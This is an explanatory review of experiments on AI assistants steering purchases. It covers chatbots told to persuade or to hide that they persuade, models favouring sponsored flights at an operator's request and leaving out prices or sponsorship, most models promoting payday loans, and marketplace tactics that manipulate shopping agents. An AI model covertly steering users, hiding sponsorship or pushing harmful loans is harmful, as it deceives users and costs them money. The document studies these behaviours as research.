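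Whenever the chatbot searched the catalogue, the software returned the five closest matches and randomly marked one as sponsored. The search page showed ten books at a time, two of them sponsored. Because the software chose at random, the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They could then keep their book or exchange it for $1. Next, the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again.

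| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the sponsored books | Fall in the share keeping their book after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about 5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points |
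| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about 5 points |

(The third column is an average score. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and the others scored the fraction of the books they named that really were sponsored.)

The first two rows compare a search page with a chatbot that also lists sponsored books first. The 4.4-point difference is not statistically significant. The chatbot's 26.8% is significantly above the 20% expected by chance, so listing the sponsored books first in the chat may have added about 7 points. That would be an effect of order rather than composition, because the sponsored book was already among the five matches.

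Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of persuasion. The interface and the way the software drew the sponsored books were the same, but the chatbot in the third row was told to sell those books. The share of people who chose a sponsored book rose by 34.4 percentage points. With neutral descriptions, 73.2% of people chose an unsponsored book, so persuasion won over nearly half of that group, assuming it put nobody off. The lists were not identical, because each chatbot wrote its own search queries. A persuasive chatbot could in principle have searched again to find a sponsored book that suited the participant better.

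The fourth row shows the results with disclosure. People read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a label on each promoted one, but more than half still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so a modest benefit is still possible. Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one in February, so the comparison assumes the two groups of recruits were alike. The labelled chatbots wrote much the same things as the unlabelled ones, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

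Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions made it 20.5 points less persuasive than in the third row. Even so, the sponsored books did 13.8 points better than with neutral descriptions, and people were about half as likely to identify them as they were when the chatbot persuaded openly. A seller worried about its reputation might accept weaker persuasion in return for being detected less often.

### How the chatbots sold the books

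Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' sales techniques into eleven types and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. When the chatbots were free to persuade openly, they praised nearly every sponsored book and wrote an average of 67 more words about each than about unsponsored books. They also tied sponsored books to the participant's own tastes more often, by 65 points. Outright false claims were rare.

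The chatbots also attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Both techniques predicted persuasion better than any form of praise. A chatbot that attached caveats only to unsponsored books was about 21 points more likely to succeed than one that treated both kinds alike, if its other techniques were the same.

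That figure doesn't prove that caveats caused the choices. The chatbots picked their techniques during the conversation, and a participant who already liked the sponsored book may have made it easy for the chatbot to dismiss the others. Testing the techniques properly would require assigning them at random.

If the caveats and flat descriptions do influence choices, their effect is close to that of leaving a book out. A reader who gets half a sentence about a book and no reason to consider it is in much the same position as one who never saw it, yet an auditor who checked only which books appeared would count it as offered. The chatbots that hid their intentions relied less on this method, and the difference in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8.

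### Who notices

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did identified the books it favoured with an average accuracy of 80%. When the chatbot hid its intentions, 14.6% reported bias and their accuracy was 68%. People therefore had more trouble suspecting bias than telling which books the chatbot favoured once they suspected it.

Werner and colleagues found much more awareness, with about 61% of participants correctly guessing that the assistant was steering them. But they had told participants in advance that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They also paid £2 for correct answers about the steering, and there were only two books, which makes lopsided attention easier to spot. Because the assistant steered everyone, a person who suspects every chatbot would have been counted as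 noticing the steering. A comparison group with a neutral assistant would have shown how many people see steering where there is none.

Sabour and colleagues did have a neutral group, but they only counted people who brought up hidden motives unprompted. For purchases, nobody mentioned an ulterior motive with the neutral assistant, compared with 13.2% when it had a hidden aim and 28.9% when it also had a list of tactics. The tactics seem to have made people more suspicious of the assistant without making it more effective. For emotional problems, under 10% of each group mentioned an ulterior motive. Most people described even the manipulative assistants as helpful.

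Knowing that an assistant is steering them doesn't always stop people from being influenced. In the Murakami experiment, the assistant still swayed participants who knew, though perhaps less than it did the others. A person can recognise a sales pitch and still find the book appealing. Some may also have thought the advice was good despite its source, and they had little reason to resist it because the two novels had similar ratings and prices.

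People do react when they learn what happened. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, labelled ones or unlabelled ones. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly, but after disclosure they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. Salvi and colleagues saw a smaller reaction in what people did. The share who kept their book fell by 5 points from about 35%, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

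### Separating the list from the words

The composer did not add a decoy, stretch the range or remove a better option in any of these experiments, so even the 61.2% figure is evidence only about persuasion. The decoy experiments in earlier sections had no chatbot arguing for the target.

One experiment could measure both. Suppose researchers show everyone laptops A and B and a third laptop, which is either worse than both (950 euros and 7 hours), the decoy D (950 euros and 13 hours) or the better laptop E (650 euros and 13 hours). They write two sets of descriptions in advance, one neutral and one that promotes B, and randomly assign each person to one of the six combinations. The table gives invented results for the share of people who choose B.

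| Third laptop | Neutral text | Text that promotes B |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than both | 50% | 75% |
| Decoy D | 55% | 80% |
| Better laptop E | 5% | 35% |

The neutral column shows the effect of composition alone. B gains 5 points when D replaces the useless laptop, and 45 when the useless laptop replaces E. The top row shows the effect of persuasion alone, which adds 25 points. The bottom row shows how well persuasion can sell B when a better laptop is in plain view.

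Suppose the researchers had compared only two groups, one that saw E with neutral text and one that saw the useless laptop with the sales pitch. They would have seen B's share rise from 5% to 75%, but not how much of the rise came from the list. Removing E before adding the sales pitch accounts for 45 of the 70 points, while removing it afterward accounts for only 40. The researchers need the four corner cells of the table to see that the two effects don't simply add up.

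The researchers would have to write the text themselves, because a live chatbot's words change with its list. If the list included D, the chatbot would point out that B is cheaper and runs longer, so participants would see an argument for B as well as the decoy. The researchers would also have to describe each laptop at the same length and randomize the order.

Sample size is another obstacle. When shares are near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

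n = 4 / d²,

where d is the smallest difference the researchers want to be able to detect. (This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference.) A difference of 10 points requires about 400 people per group, which is what Salvi and colleagues used. A decoy effect of 2 points, like the one estimated from wine purchases, would require about 10,000. Omitting a clearly better laptop should have a much larger effect, so that part of the experiment would be cheap.

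No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have crossed the two in this way with people using an AI assistant. In the closest study, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. They then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio, with or without a short written rationale, and could revise their choices.

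On a scale where the conservative portfolio is 0 and the aggressive one is 1, seeing the aggressive advice moved people's final portfolios up by 0.37 on average. The figure was 0.32 without the rationale and 0.41 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the book experiment, because a fixed paragraph under a table is much less persuasive than a conversation about someone's tastes. Neither portfolio served a hidden aim. Two versions of GPT gave different advice from the same information, which is a good example of steering that nobody intended. All eleven products stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment separates the effect of the advice from that of its explanation, but doesn't test the effect of changing which products people see.

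Two other papers each cover half of the design. The experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) gave 240 people making an investment decision the same AI recommendation and evidence, and varied only the AI's style and how it framed its arguments. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a shortlist of two can include the consumer's best product and still lead them to buy the worse one because of how the two compare. The film experiment described earlier varied decoys with real people, but in a conventional list of recommendations. Li tested slanted questions only on simulated shoppers, and a check with a different AI model as the shopper produced just eight complete comparisons.

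### Small stakes, imaginary purchases and single conversations

Choosing the wrong novel matters little, and many participants in the book experiment don't seem to have cared much about their book. Between 61% and 70% took the dollar instead, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction, but it is just as consistent with participants having no strong preference among the books. People without strong preferences are easy to steer, so the same chatbot might have much less influence on someone choosing a 900-euro laptop.

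*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who believed their own bonus money was at stake. In the financial task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one while the model secretly argued for one of them, and then could stake a small bonus on their strategy. A control group read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model.

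In finance, the model reversed more people's preferences than the cards did and made them more willing to stake the bonus. For public policy, it made them more willing to sign a petition but not significantly more willing to donate. In health, where people chose between two supplements, it had no significant effect on willingness to pay for a trial. Because the cards were slanted too, these comparisons show only what a conversation adds to one-sided text, and the model's effect could be larger when compared with neutral information. People can clearly be swayed even when a small bonus is at stake. But the results differed between topics, so it is risky to extrapolate from books to laptops, and no experiment here involved a purchase as large as a laptop.

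The objection that the purchases were hypothetical applies fully to the first two experiments but less to the third, where people expected a real book. Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work for the marketing firm Scrunch AI, studied everyday behaviour in *From Prompt to Purchase*. They combined volunteers' browsing records with their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and looked at brands that a user had not recently searched for or visited.

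In the week after an assistant recommended such a brand, 7.2% of users searched for it on Google, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier weeks. Visits to retailers' product pages rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. When the assistant mentioned a brand without recommending it, searches rose by only 1.8 points. Iannelli and Ai did not observe purchases or publish their sample size. The recommendations were also not randomly assigned, so some users may have become interested in the brand during the conversation itself.

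Their data are also relevant to a less obvious weakness of the experiments, whose participants could not easily check the advice. Salvi and colleagues asked people not to look up the books elsewhere, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let them leave the browser window. A laptop buyer can do both, but people who search may mostly look up what the assistant has already shown them, which would do little to reveal an omission. When brands were compared for the same answers, searches rose by 4.4 points for those the assistant recommended and by only 0.6 points for competitors it hadn't named.

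Each experiment took place in a single session, so the experiments can't show whether people grow wiser or more trusting over time. Sabour and colleagues found that participants with emotional problems to solve moved to harmful options somewhat more often in later situations, which hints at growing trust, but the trend was not statistically significant. Someone who learns that an assistant steered one purchase may well discount its advice on the next, but in the book experiment most people learned of the steering only because the researchers told them.

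## Do assistants tilt their own shortlists?

In the book experiment, researchers told the chatbot to sell certain books. A real shopping assistant might favour some products because the company that runs it told it to, but it might also do so without being told. These cases need different remedies, because deleting an instruction would not remove a bias in the model or its search results.

### When the operator asks

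In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in the role of an assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from users, named three randomly chosen airlines as sponsors and asked, but did not order, the model to favour their flights. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost little more than half as much.

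Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Users didn't know which flights were available, so a reply that named only the expensive flight would have left the cheaper one out of their options.

A mild request was enough here, but in Li's test of slanted questions, just telling the model who benefited changed nothing. Perhaps models respond more to requests than to information about who benefits.

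A follow-up experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this. They told the models the site's commission and the user's wealth, then fitted the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (p₀ − p₁)/w + γ × r × p₁,

where p₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, p₀ the price of the other one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. α is the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsored flight, β its concern for the user's costs and γ its concern for the company's income. If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the difference is 75% of the wealth of someone with $1,000 but 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. A model with a positive β therefore protects the poorer user more. Most models were sensitive to the user's costs, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

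Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found the same pattern. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by no more than 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. Even when the user's wealth was only implied, the 23 models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged.

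### Hidden prices and hidden sponsors

In another test by Wu and colleagues, the user had already chosen a flight and asked the assistant to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the user and how much the model reasoned first.

This gives the user two options instead of one. The sponsored flight was more expensive and otherwise similar, so the user's own choice dominated it, or nearly did. If the sponsored flight worked like a decoy, it would make the user's choice look better. An operator who wants the sponsored flight to look better has to praise it or hide its price.

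On average, the models left out the price in 21% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. The rate was about 90% for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, both older models, and 24% for Qwen 3 Next. It was close to zero for Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers found no false statements about the flights.

Models failed to disclose the sponsorship much more often, in 65% of such replies on average and at least 95% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, but the word implies a motive that the test can't establish. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, so it may have listed an alternative without explaining why, which would still leave the user unaware of the sponsorship.

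These rates also depend on which AI model scores the replies. GPT-4o judged whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship. When Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment and gave the same 1,000 replies to three AI judges, one labelled 5% of them as concealment and the other two labelled about a third. The judges' scores matched much more closely on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight.

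### Payday loans

Wu and colleagues also told each model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, then had a user in financial trouble ask for advice. Payday loans are short-term and very expensive. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of replies, while every other model in this test did so in at least 60%. Claude's result shows that a model given a sponsorship instruction can still decline to promote something harmful.

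Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They counted a reply as promoting payday loans if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it was a warning. By that measure, the open models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to show that, because even if none of them was a warning, the true share of warnings could be around 10%. The rate would still be very high after correcting for an error of that size.

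### What a comparison table can fix

Maier and colleagues also repeated the basic flight test on the twelve models, with a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700. They then added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request from the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
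|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Drop the booking-site role and act as an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on the open models. The starting rate ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the AI judge, but the rate after this request was below 2% with all three judges.

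A table could help for two reasons. It gives every product the same columns, whereas in prose an assistant can praise one product and dismiss another in half a sentence, as the chatbots in the book experiment did. The model also writes down the prices before it chooses, and a recommendation to pay double looks odd directly below them.

However, the last request both asked for a table and told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The instruction to pick the cheapest flight had already brought the open models down to 2.4% on its own, so the table can explain little of their improvement. A cleaner test would ask for a table without telling the model how to choose. Similarly, Maier and colleagues observe that the user's request worked better than telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer, which lowered its rate from 45% to 26%. But the system prompt didn't say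 which flight to pick. An operator who wanted cheap recommendations could have asked for them, or deleted the line about sponsors.

The rule "pick the cheapest" works well when the flights are similar, but it could go wrong for laptops even with a complete table. Suppose laptop A costs 600 euros and has 8 hours of battery life, laptop E costs 650 euros and has 13 hours, and both are acceptable. The rule selects A, but the user from the earlier examples would be 200 euros better off with E.

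A table also can't tell readers which options are missing from it. In the experiment, the model was given both flights, so "every flight" meant those two. An assistant that searches the web for laptops has no complete list. If its search returns only A and B, the table will compare them fairly but won't show that E exists. The assistant also chooses the columns, so it can leave out the attribute on which a product does best.

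### What assistants recommend without a sponsor's request

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested what ordinary users get when they ask for product recommendations. They took 117 such requests from public collections of real chatbot conversations. In early September 2026, working from the Netherlands and without logging in, they sent each request three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. They also sent the requests to OpenAI's and Google's APIs, which software developers use to connect to the companies' models.

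| In answers that recommended a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Average overlap in products when the request was repeated | 18% | 29% | 42% |

The first two rows concern persuasion. A phrase such as "my pick" promotes one item on a list without changing which items are there.

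The third row shows the overlap between answers, which is the number of products that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two lists of five laptops have two in common, they contain eight different laptops, so their overlap is 2/8, or 25%. ChatGPT's average overlap was below 25%, and its answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

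An assistant's shortlists can change from one answer to the next whether or not they are tilted. If an assistant picked five good laptops at random each time, its answers would overlap very little, but no manufacturer would benefit. An assistant that always recommended Samsung phones could also have no overlap, by naming a different model each time. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to count brands over many repetitions. The audit's main results instead measure the concentration of sources.

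The assistants weren't especially concentrated by that measure. The ten websites ChatGPT displayed most often made up 19% of all the websites it displayed, and the figure was similar for Gemini and 24% for AI Overviews. But the assistants drew on different parts of the web. For the same request, ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of 5.4% of their websites, and in about three quarters of comparisons they shared none. More than half of ChatGPT's sources were editorial or product-review sites, most often TechRadar and Tom's Guide. A laptop those reviewers never tested may be unlikely to make the list.

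Maier and colleagues ran the flight experiments through APIs, as researchers usually do, so their rates may not carry over to the products that consumers use. In the audit, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API shared only 12% of their websites when they received the same request a fraction of a second apart.

### Popular choices and narrow choices

An assistant that draws on many sources might still favour the same kinds of product. *The Basic B*** Effect* compared AI agents' choices with people's own on distinctiveness (how few other people make the same choices) and diversity (how wide a range the choices cover). The results are more mixed than the title suggests.

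In its main experiment, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from 150 films, then did the same with books and podcasts. Two AI agents chose from the same items. The generic agent knew nothing about the person, while the personalised one had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, but slightly more diverse. The personalised agent chose more distinctive items than people did, but its choices for each person were more similar to one another.

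An earlier study in the same paper used real Facebook data from 1,000 people. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a person already followed, and its choices were compared with random picks from the same pairs. Both agents leaned toward popular pages, the personalised one less so. Both also chose from a narrower range of topics, and the personalised one's range was the narrower of the two. The two studies' results conflict on whether personalised agents make people's choices more ordinary, but personalisation reduced variety somewhat in both.

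The film experiment also tested something closer to an assistant that leaves the final choice to the user. People saw the 150 items in random order, sorted by a generic model or sorted by a personalised one. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse their choices were. An assistant that rearranges a full catalogue may therefore narrow choices very little, but one that shows only the top five could have a much larger effect, because people can't scroll down to what it left out.

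### Where the narrowing might come from

*The Basic B*** Effect* attributes the pull toward popular items to training. A language model learns which words are likely to follow others, and famous films appear in far more text than obscure ones. This pull can narrow a list even if the training text is fair. Suppose 40% of online discussions recommend laptop A, 35% recommend B and 25% recommend E. A model that reproduced those proportions would name E a quarter of the time, but a model that always gave the likeliest answer would never name it.

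The explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models on different text. The film experiment rules out one alternative, that a search engine had already removed the obscure items, because the agents received all 150.

The paper did test two other causes. Agents narrowed choices more when they picked one item at a time than when they picked the whole set at once. This may be because the safest single choice for a thriller fan is always another thriller, whereas someone choosing ten films at once is more likely to include a comedy. Agents also narrowed choices more when they knew the person's past film choices than when they had only a general summary of them. But agents that knew those choices were better at recognising who had unusual tastes, so developers may have to choose between accuracy and variety.

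When an assistant searches the web, retrieval can narrow the list before the model compares any products. In the audit, searches through OpenAI's API returned an average of 37 pages per request, and the answers cited 3 of them. The uncited pages may still have influenced the answer, so these figures don't show how many products the model rejected. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI shopping agents are less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, though they search more widely than people do. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* argues that models also prefer some sources to others when selecting from search results. Sellers can try to exploit these tendencies, which is a separate problem from unintended bias.

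### What the companies promise

According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended ads to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI expanded them to 31 European markets in August, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report, and the ads appear most often when users ask for product recommendations.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's product results are not advertisements. This is a policy about payment, and these studies neither contradict nor confirm it. Researchers wrote the system prompts for the flight experiments, so the results show what a model may do if an operator asks it to favour sponsors, not that OpenAI makes such a request. The September audit observed ChatGPT itself but didn't compare advertisers' products with others.

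An outside researcher could test for an effect of advertising by recording how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after that brand starts advertising, with brands that never advertise as a comparison. Because the lists are unstable, detecting a change of 5 percentage points could take about 1,600 answers in each period, by the rule of thumb from the previous section. The audit sent 351 requests to each assistant. Even if the test found no effect of advertising, a brand could still appear too often because reviewers write about it more.

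## Can the options shown to an AI model steer the shortlist it makes?

Before an assistant shows a user two laptops, the model behind it has to pick them from a larger set. A seller who can influence that choice doesn't need to influence the user directly.

### From the seller to the user

A request for a laptop passes through five steps:

1. Manufacturers decide which laptops to sell, at what price, and how to describe them.
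2. A shopping platform ranks the listings and may sell the top places.
3. The model searches the platform and reads some of the listings.
4. The model compares those laptops and puts a few on a shortlist.
5. The user buys one of them, or none.

Sellers can act at the first step and platforms at the second. Either way, the result for laptop B is

share who buy B = share who are shown B × share of those who then choose it.

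If the assistant shows B to half of its users and half of those buy it, B sells 25 units per 100 users. If B's manufacturer launches the decoy D (950 euros, 13 hours) and the model then shows B to 60% of users, sales rise to 30 units per 100 users, even if the model never shows anyone D. In the binoculars experiment, a decoy made shoppers distrust the seller, but users who never see D can't notice that there is a decoy.

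The second share can change too. Suppose a decoy leads the model to shortlist B instead of laptop E, which is better for almost everyone. Users then see only A and B, and more of them settle for B because E was omitted.

D might affect the shortlist even when it is out of stock. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* describes a phantom attraction effect, in which a dominated option makes people more likely to choose the target even though the dominated option is unavailable. A model that reads an old page listing D might react in the same way, but that is a guess.

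Sellers can also change the words in a listing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites evidence that a new title alone can make recommenders built on language models show an item more often. The recommenders' overall performance barely changes, so a developer who monitors only average quality could miss the effect. The audit measures such cues in money, by varying prices until the cue no longer decides the choice. For example, a badge is worth 40 euros if it lets a product be priced 40 euros higher before the model switches to a rival.

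### Early decoy experiments on models

In 2023, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues reported in *Instructed to Bias* that language models showed a decoy effect after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In 2024, Valkanova and Yordanov tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias in Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. Both models chose a candidate more often when the list also included someone who was worse than that candidate on at least one criterion and better on none. Warning the models about the decoy effect did not remove it.

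Also in 2024, Liu and He compared people and models as judges of online health information. A piece of misinformation could seem more credible beside a more blatant piece, and this happened across more topics and conditions with the models than with people.

These models are now several generations old, and their results are easy to overstate. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models how sellers and platforms could exploit AI shoppers, with decoys as one of four methods. It describes the AI models' decoy effect as consistent with shifts of 20–30% in people, but the average shift in the 1982 experiment was much smaller, and many later experiments with realistic products found no shift.

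### Why an extra option can change a model's answer

A language model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a score and then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is a standard model of choice from economics. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores for answering "A" and "B", then

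P(B) / P(A) = e^((u(B) − u(A)) / τ),

where τ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes answers more random as it rises. This is Luce's rule. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) would therefore hold automatically if adding D left the scores of A and B alone. But the model computes both scores from the whole prompt, and D is now part of it.

Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models with investments described by their expected return and risk. The models reliably rejected a dominated investment, but adding one could still change how strongly they preferred one of the other two. The models' order of preference stayed fairly stable, so the change affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent between those two.

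Suppose A and B have equal scores, and adding the decoy D puts B ahead by 0.4. At a temperature of 1, B's share of the choices between A and B rises from 50% to 60%. At 0.2 it rises to 88%, and at a temperature near zero the model picks B every time. If A had started 1 ahead, D would shrink its lead to 0.6, and near zero the model would still pick A every time. A decoy might change a few in every hundred choices people make, but with a low-temperature model it could change the answer for everyone who sends the same request or for no one.

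*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested a commercial model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option on a list. Jev sorted texts, such as messages from bank customers, by topic or purpose. Every label the researchers added to the list changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival, even an unrelated label that got at most 0.1% of the probability.

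However, a label similar to the wrong answer made the wrong answer less likely. The average shift would move an even split to about 52.5% for the correct label. This is a similarity effect, whereas a decoy should make the option it resembles more likely to be chosen. The result doesn't show how Jev would treat laptop D, because a label that resembles another isn't worse than it in every respect.

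The distortion grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, the typical shift would turn an even split into roughly 73 to 27. An assistant that compares dozens of listings at once may therefore be more exposed to this distortion than one that compares three.

Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option. The scores then barely depended on what else was listed, but the model picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Seeing the options together apparently helps the model choose well but also lets an irrelevant option influence its choice.

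### Digital twins

The most direct recent test of decoys used *digital twins*, which are language models that answer as a particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. The participants and their twins then completed 19 new studies, including one that used product choices to test the attraction and compromise effects.

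People showed the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. The twins showed no attraction effect and a reversed compromise effect, meaning that an option did worse against its rival when it was in the middle. Adding laptop C to help B would therefore have hurt B with the twins.

A reversed compromise effect can be rational. Consistent choosers with different tastes would produce one, because C would take its buyers from B. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the ways twins distort human behaviour. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that, in one study, twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory, than like people.

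This is the best evidence here that models can resist decoys. But a twin's task is to predict what someone would choose, whereas an assistant's is to find what suits them, and the same model might behave differently in the two roles. The twins also weren't very accurate. Across all 19 studies, the average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.20.

### Defaults, suggestions and wording

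Other experiments changed the presentation of the options. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, used a game in which players choose a basket of prizes and spend points to see what is inside. They marked one basket as the default, suggested a basket, reduced the points needed to reveal some information, or revealed some of it in advance.

When one basket was the default, people chose it 88% of the time, up from 51% without a default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved much like people. People accepted a suggestion made at the start of the game 37% of the time, while all eight models accepted it more often, between 62% and 99% of the time.

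Being easily led sometimes raised GPT-4o's score and sometimes lowered it. The default was the basket with the most prizes, and GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 points without a default to 180 with one. By contrast, it scored 171 points without a suggestion but at most 159 with an early one.

One version of the game came closer to changing the option set by adding a sixth basket, with its best contents already visible, after the player had chosen from five. People switched to it 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, but o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only about 15% of the time or less. The new basket came with a recommendation, so the effect of the longer list can't be separated from the effect of the advice.

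*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested how prices, ratings, order and short persuasive messages affect shopping agents' choices. In one check with three products, being the highest rated raised a product's chance of selection by 74 to 98 percentage points across six models, and being the cheapest raised it by 42 to 57. A decoy has little effect when one number nearly decides the choice, so a seller would do better to improve its product's rating.

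Listing a product first lowered its chances by 16 to 37 points in that check. But in another test, cited in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, agents chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Position clearly affects these models' choices, but a seller can't assume that the same position helps everywhere.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, and varied the reason for the purchase. The request presented the purchase as either a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward, or a practical need, such as a routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the purchase was for pleasure as when it was for a practical need.

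Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the wording. Gemma 27B was about three times as sensitive as the much smaller Gemma 4B, though the two largest Qwen models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Letting the four Qwen models reason before answering didn't reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them.

Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because a user who calls a laptop a treat has said something about what they want. Recommending a better laptop because the user is paying with a gift card is harder to justify, since they can keep any unspent balance either way. Neither case is a decoy effect, because the two products stayed the same.

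### A marketplace with its own interests

Li, Epperson and colleagues (*CAVEAT*, 2026) studied agents that search, compare and buy on their own in nine simulated marketplaces. Each request set firm requirements, such as a maximum price, and asked for the best product on one or more attributes. Of the products that met the requirements, exactly one was best on all of those attributes.

Each marketplace had a plain version and a version that used eight sales tactics to favour randomly chosen products, never the best one. Both versions had the same products and prices, and neither contained false information. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts on the plain sites but only 17.3% on the sites that used the tactics.

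The researchers also tested each tactic alone on a general retail site. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, with 60 attempts per row.

| Tactic | What the site does | Bought the best product |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shows products in a neutral order | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | Puts promoted products in labelled places near the top | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Puts its favoured products first by default | 75.0% |
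| Drip pricing | Shows the full price of the required version only on the product page | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects or highlights add-ons and upgrades | 90.0% |
| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and reference prices | 93.3% |
| Friction | Makes some choices and corrections take more steps | 95.0% |
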